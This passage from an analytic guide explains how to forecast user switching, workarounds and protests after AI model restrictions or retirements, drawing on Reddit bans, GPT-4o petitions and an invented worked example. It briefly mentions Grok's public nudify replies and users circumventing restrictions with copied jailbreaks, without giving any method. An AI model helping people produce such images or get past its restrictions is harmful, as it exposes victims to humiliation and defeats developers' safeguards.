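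These persistent users would be the most useful people to follow after a stricter limit. Other services may not give them everything they had on X. Fontana and colleagues explain that before Grok, someone had to find a suitable tool, supply a photo, generate the image in private and then post it elsewhere. Grok combined these steps in one public reply. A nudify site can still produce the image, but it doesn't provide an immediate audience, so people who mainly want to humiliate someone in public may be less likely to switch than people who want the picture for themselves.

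## Building a forecast and checking it

A forecaster who has just read about r/The_Donald or #Keep4o will tend to expect a similar reaction next time. The usual protection is to start with the outside view, checking how often a reaction followed in similar cases before looking at the details of the new one. The guidance in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of test environments for AI forecasting agents, recommends this order so that one memorable but unusual case doesn't determine the estimate.

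*Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) applies the idea to companies. It compares 43 expert forecasts of Amazon's growth with the record of 1,073 similar firms. The experts may have had good reasons for optimism, since Amazon is known for growing fast, but the researchers argue that forecasters should reconsider when expert forecasts differ from the wider record. No record of model restrictions is that large, so a forecaster has to put together a much smaller one by hand.

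### The steps in order

1. Name the restriction precisely, including what users lose, on what date and with how much notice. "OpenAI is retiring o3" is too vague, because the company announced in May 2026 that this reasoning model would leave ChatGPT but remain available through the API.

2. Count the people affected, meaning those who recently used what the developer is taking away. A developer can find this number in its logs. An outsider usually has to work with a range.

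3. Find out whether these people form a community. Look for a space they share, leaders who could announce a destination, and a cause that matters to them beyond the product. Count the active members of that community separately from everyone else affected.

4. List the substitutes and what each would cost a user in money, effort and lost history. Include the developer's own replacement, which many people will use without ever choosing it. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1, existing conversations simply continued on newer models.

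5. Choose the closest past cases, including at least one in which little happened. What users lost and whether they could stay matter more here than whether the subject is similar.

6. Forecast switching, workarounds and protest separately. One person can do all three, so the numbers need not add up to the number affected. Note beside each figure whether it rests on a fact, an inference or a guess.

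7. Fix the measures before the restriction takes effect. "There will be a backlash" can never be wrong, whereas "a petition will pass 1,000 signatures within 30 days" can.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a company stops its chatbot from imitating the voices of famous people and closes the forum on its website where people shared the results. The chatbot has 1,000,000 users. In the past month, 2% of them (20,000) used the voice feature, and 5% of those (1,000) belong to the forum. Everyone can keep their account.

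The forum members are in roughly the same position as a banned community because they lose their meeting place. After r/The_Donald moved, it had about 35% as many daily users as before. If the same share of the forum's members stay active at a new site, about 350 people will remain.

The record of r/The_Donald is almost no help in predicting what 19,000 of the 20,000 affected users will do, because they used the function alone. Applying the 35% to all 20,000 would give a forecast of 7,000 people gathering at the new site, seven times as many as ever belonged to the forum.

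The rate is also uncertain, but it matters less than the choice of base. Using the limits of about 11% and 48% for r/The_Donald, between 110 and 480 forum members would move to the new site, a little more than a fourfold difference. Choosing the wrong base multiplies the estimate by 20. A forecaster with limited time to improve the estimate should therefore spend it finding out who belongs to the forum.

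Who belongs to the forum also needs checking, because the 35% describes daily users, and many forum members may have registered once and never returned. r/GreatAwakening had about three subscribers for every person who had posted in the previous six months. If the invented forum is similar, only about 333 of its members are active, and the forecast drops from 350 to about 117.

The forecast also assumes that someone has prepared a place for users to go, as r/The_Donald's moderators had. If nobody has, r/Incels is a better guide. Its range of 2% to 13% would give a forecast of 20 to 130 people out of 1,000.

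The forecaster needs a separate estimate for the 19,000 people outside the forum. Applying r/FatPeopleHate's 4% rate of complete departure gives 760 people, which is probably too high because people outside the forum can still use all the other features. Many more could use a rival only for voices without leaving, so the forecaster has to decide in advance whether that counts as switching.

### Counting talk instead of people

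Outsiders can rarely see who has switched, so they tend to count what people write. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, by Shahan Ahmed, shows how misleading these counts can be. For several Reddit bans, Ahmed estimated the share of posts and comments in the corresponding Voat communities that were about moving between platforms, comparing the 90 days before each ban with the 90 days starting on the day of the ban. Multiplying each share by the total number of interactions gives a rough count of posts and comments about moving.

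| Banned subreddit | Voat interactions, before and after | Share about moving | Estimated number about moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/FatPeopleHate | 180 → 46,750 | 3.81% → 0.56% | 7 → 262 |
| r/GreatAwakening | 3,727 → 36,051 | 0.11% → 0.43% | 4 → 155 |
| r/CringeAnarchy | 369 → 2,048 | 6.33% → 0.81% | 23 → 17 |

For r/FatPeopleHate, talk about moving fell by 85% as a share of activity but rose nearly 40-fold in amount, because total activity rose 260-fold. A forecast of "more talk of migration" would therefore be right if measured by amount and wrong if measured by share. For r/CringeAnarchy, both the share and the estimated amount fell, even though activity grew more than fivefold. Activity there began rising before the ban, so the ban can't explain all of the growth.

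These figures do not count people. Monti and colleagues estimated more than 10,000 arrivals each from r/FatPeopleHate and r/GreatAwakening, so most newcomers evidently never wrote about having moved.

The relevant posts are hard to find. Ahmed tested a keyword search for talk of moving and found that it had a precision of 0.20, meaning that only one in five of the posts it picked out was really about moving. Its recall was 0.13, meaning that it found 13% of the posts it should have found. On a site with 100 posts about moving, the search would find 13 of them and add about 52 others by mistake. The total of 65 would look plausible even though most of the posts in it were wrong.

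Ahmed therefore relied on a human reader, who judged 609 interactions. The reader saw up to 25 from each group, such as posts that matched no keyword, and each judgment then counted in proportion to the size of its group:

weight = number of interactions in the group / number read

If 40,000 interactions matched no keyword and the reader saw 25 of them, each would stand for 1,600. If the reader decided that one of those 25 was about moving, an estimate of 262 would rise to more than 1,800. Ahmed reports that the direct migration figures were sensitive to posts the reader was unsure about, and there was no second reader to compare with. The fall in the share for r/FatPeopleHate is therefore more believable than the exact count of 262.

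Counting posts also overstates the size of a protest. #Keep4o averaged about ten posts per account, so a forecast of 5,000 protesters could seem correct if there were 5,000 posts, even though only about 500 people had taken part.

Users can also change how they word a complaint while the grievance stays the same. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) studied Reddit posts before and after new AI models came out. Anthropic announced weekly usage limits about two weeks before releasing Claude 4.1 and imposed them about three weeks after the release. The share of posts about prices and limits halved after the release, from 12.2% to 6.1%. The researchers found that users still objected to the limits, but had moved from complaining about the announcement to describing how they were cut off in the middle of their work. A forecaster who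 tracked only complaints about the announcement would have thought that the anger was fading.

### Adding the quiet cases

Researchers and journalists mostly write about restrictions that cause trouble. If developers impose 100 restrictions and ten lead to a large campaign, the true rate is 10%. But if researchers study eight of those ten and only two of the other 90, 80% of the published cases will involve a campaign. Research on bans has a similar bias, because Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose r/The_Donald and r/Incels partly because their leaders had backed a move to another platform.

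GPT-4o is the obvious example among AI models. Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026) reported 21,900 signatures soon after OpenAI retired the model in February. But GPT-4o was only one of nine models that OpenAI retired from ChatGPT, or scheduled for retirement, between February and August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI retired GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and GPT-5 on the same day as GPT-4o. It retired GPT-5.1 in March and scheduled GPT-5 Thinking mini, GPT-4.5 and o3 for retirement by the end of August.

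The retirement of o3 drew little organised reaction. OpenAI gave 90 days' notice, and a user started a petition, *Save ChatGPT O3*, about halfway through that period. It aimed for 10,000 signatures, but its page shows 52. *Easing Compute Capacity Constraints*, a news report on the announcement, said developers generally saw the retirement as manageable.

GPT-5.1 is a second quiet case, though some of its users were unhappy. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Please don’t retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, they explained why they found its successor worse for creative writing and long projects. Someone replied that a forum thread could not reverse the decision. A petition, *Keep GPT-51 keep4o available on ChatGPT*, opened on the day of the retirement and closed with 29 supporters. Its page lists the campaign as a success, but OpenAI's release notes do not record the model's return, so a petition's own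 status is another measure to avoid.

Of the nine retired models in the count, only GPT-4o drew a mass petition, a rate of 11%. A forecaster who knew only about GPT-4o would think a mass petition almost certain after a retirement. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 50%, even if the cases were independent. The cases are also related, because five of the models were retired on the same day and a campaign for one could include complaints about another. One petition for GPT-4o, with 1,196 signatures, also asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4.1. Nobody appears to have searched systematically for protests over all nine models, so the count may have missed a petition.

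The gap between GPT-4o's 21,900 signatures and o3's 52 partly reflects how many people used each model. OpenAI called o3 a model with "limited usage", and only paying customers who found it in their settings could select it. The GPT-4o petition had also been circulating since 2025. Signatures per user would be a fairer comparison, but OpenAI has not published the figures needed to calculate it.

Anthropic's model retirements could enlarge the sample. Its *Model deprecations* lists 13 versions of Claude that the company retired in 2025 and 2026, but doesn't record how users reacted. Users protested at least one retirement. IBTimes UK's *Redditors Who Believe They Are in Relationships With AI Launch Petition* describes users who tried to save Claude Sonnet 4.5, which one post presented as a replacement for GPT-4o and other models they had already lost. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available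 after its official retirement, so if few people protested that retirement, that may be why.

The GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 protests both involved attachment to a companion, so a forecaster should start above 11% for a model that many people treat as one. The starting figure should be lower for a model that people mostly build into software. In November 2026, OpenAI's developer forum listed 29 recent threads about retirements and related problems. Half of them had three replies or fewer, and the busiest had 25. A plea to keep GPT-4.1 had eight replies. Many threads were requests for technical help, which suggests that developers were busy finding replacements.

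Rahimzadeh and colleagues studied 35 model releases, which allows a broader check on how unusual a backlash is. The tone of Reddit posts changed significantly after 17 of them. The share of negative posts rose significantly after six releases and fell significantly after eight. However, most of the releases took nothing away, and negative posts are much more common than organised protest. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o without notice, was among the worst received, and the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points after its release.

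A fuller list would also include restrictions that weren't retirements. For example, WhatsApp's new terms forced OpenAI to end access to ChatGPT through WhatsApp in January 2026. More than 50 million people had used ChatGPT there, according to OpenAI's *Continuing your ChatGPT experience beyond WhatsApp* (2025), and OpenAI offered its own apps instead. Someone compiling a base rate should look up how those users responded before adding another famous protest.

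### Recording and scoring the forecast

For the invented service, the complete forecast might look like this. Each row has its own base and its own measure.

| Outcome | Forecast | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Forum members regroup | 110–480 people with a prepared site, 20–130 without | Former forum members who post at the main new site in the first 60 days |
| Affected users leave the service | Up to 800 more than usual in 30 days | Newly inactive accounts among the 20,000, minus the normal number |
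| Someone gets around the restriction | A working method appears within a week | Methods that still work when tested |
| Users organise a protest | 10% chance of 1,000 signatures in 30 days | The largest petition's public total |

The 10% comes from the nine ChatGPT retirements. It may be too high, because the invented service is far smaller than ChatGPT and 1,000 signatures would be 5% of everyone affected. The forecast for departures combines forum members with the other affected users, and 4% of that total of 20,000 is 800.

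To score the departures, the forecaster has to subtract normal turnover. If 3% of users leave in a normal month, about 600 of the 20,000 would have left anyway. If 900 leave, about 300 of those departures are extra. The forecast of 800 extra departures was then wrong by 500, a larger error than the 300 from forecasting an ordinary month. Comparing these users with similar users who never used the voice function would also show whether something else, such as a price rise, was causing people to leave.

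The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the event is a petition reaching 1,000 signatures. If none does, a forecast of 10% scores 0.01 and a forecast of 90% scores 0.81. If one does, the scores are reversed. A single restriction therefore can't show which forecaster is better. Forecasters would need to make the same kind of forecast for many restrictions, including dull ones, and compare their average scores.

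### When to drop the template

Migration rates from banned communities describe people who belonged to a community, so they can't be applied if the forecaster can't name a place where the affected users meet. Estimates should then be based on what AI users have done after refusals, price changes and earlier model retirements. A hashtag that appears after the announcement may create a meeting place. The forecaster should then revise the protest forecast, but still shouldn't count every user as a member of a community.

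The template is also a poor guide when the restricted function is a small part of what people use the model for, or when the developer's replacement does nearly the same job. Ordinary user turnover is a better starting point for a forecast in those cases. If users believe that nothing can replace what they lost, past consumer protests are more relevant than past migrations.

Some restrictions take away a tool but leave the community intact. The deepfake makers who carried on after their main site closed still had their software, so their persistence is weak evidence of how a group will respond when it loses its model but keeps its forum. If people have already downloaded the model, or can copy one working jailbreak, few may switch services, since they don't need to.

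Long notice is another warning sign, because the record of sudden bans can't show when people will move if they have months to prepare.

Other signs appear only after the restriction starts. If nobody has announced a new site by the time the invented forum closes, the forecaster should switch at once from the higher range to the lower one of 20 to 130 people. If departures after two weeks are about the same as in any other fortnight, the forecaster should go back to predicting normal turnover instead of waiting for a delayed exodus. Writing these cut-off points down beforehand helps, because a forecaster who expects a revolt can always find a few angry posts to justify waiting.

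A forecaster can test the forecast without new data by removing the most famous case from the list and forecasting again. If the chance of a mass protest falls from 80% to 15% without GPT-4o, the first figure depended on that case. The forecaster should then use 80% only for a restriction that shares GPT-4o's main features: a sudden loss, a model people treated as a companion, and a company that could still restore it.
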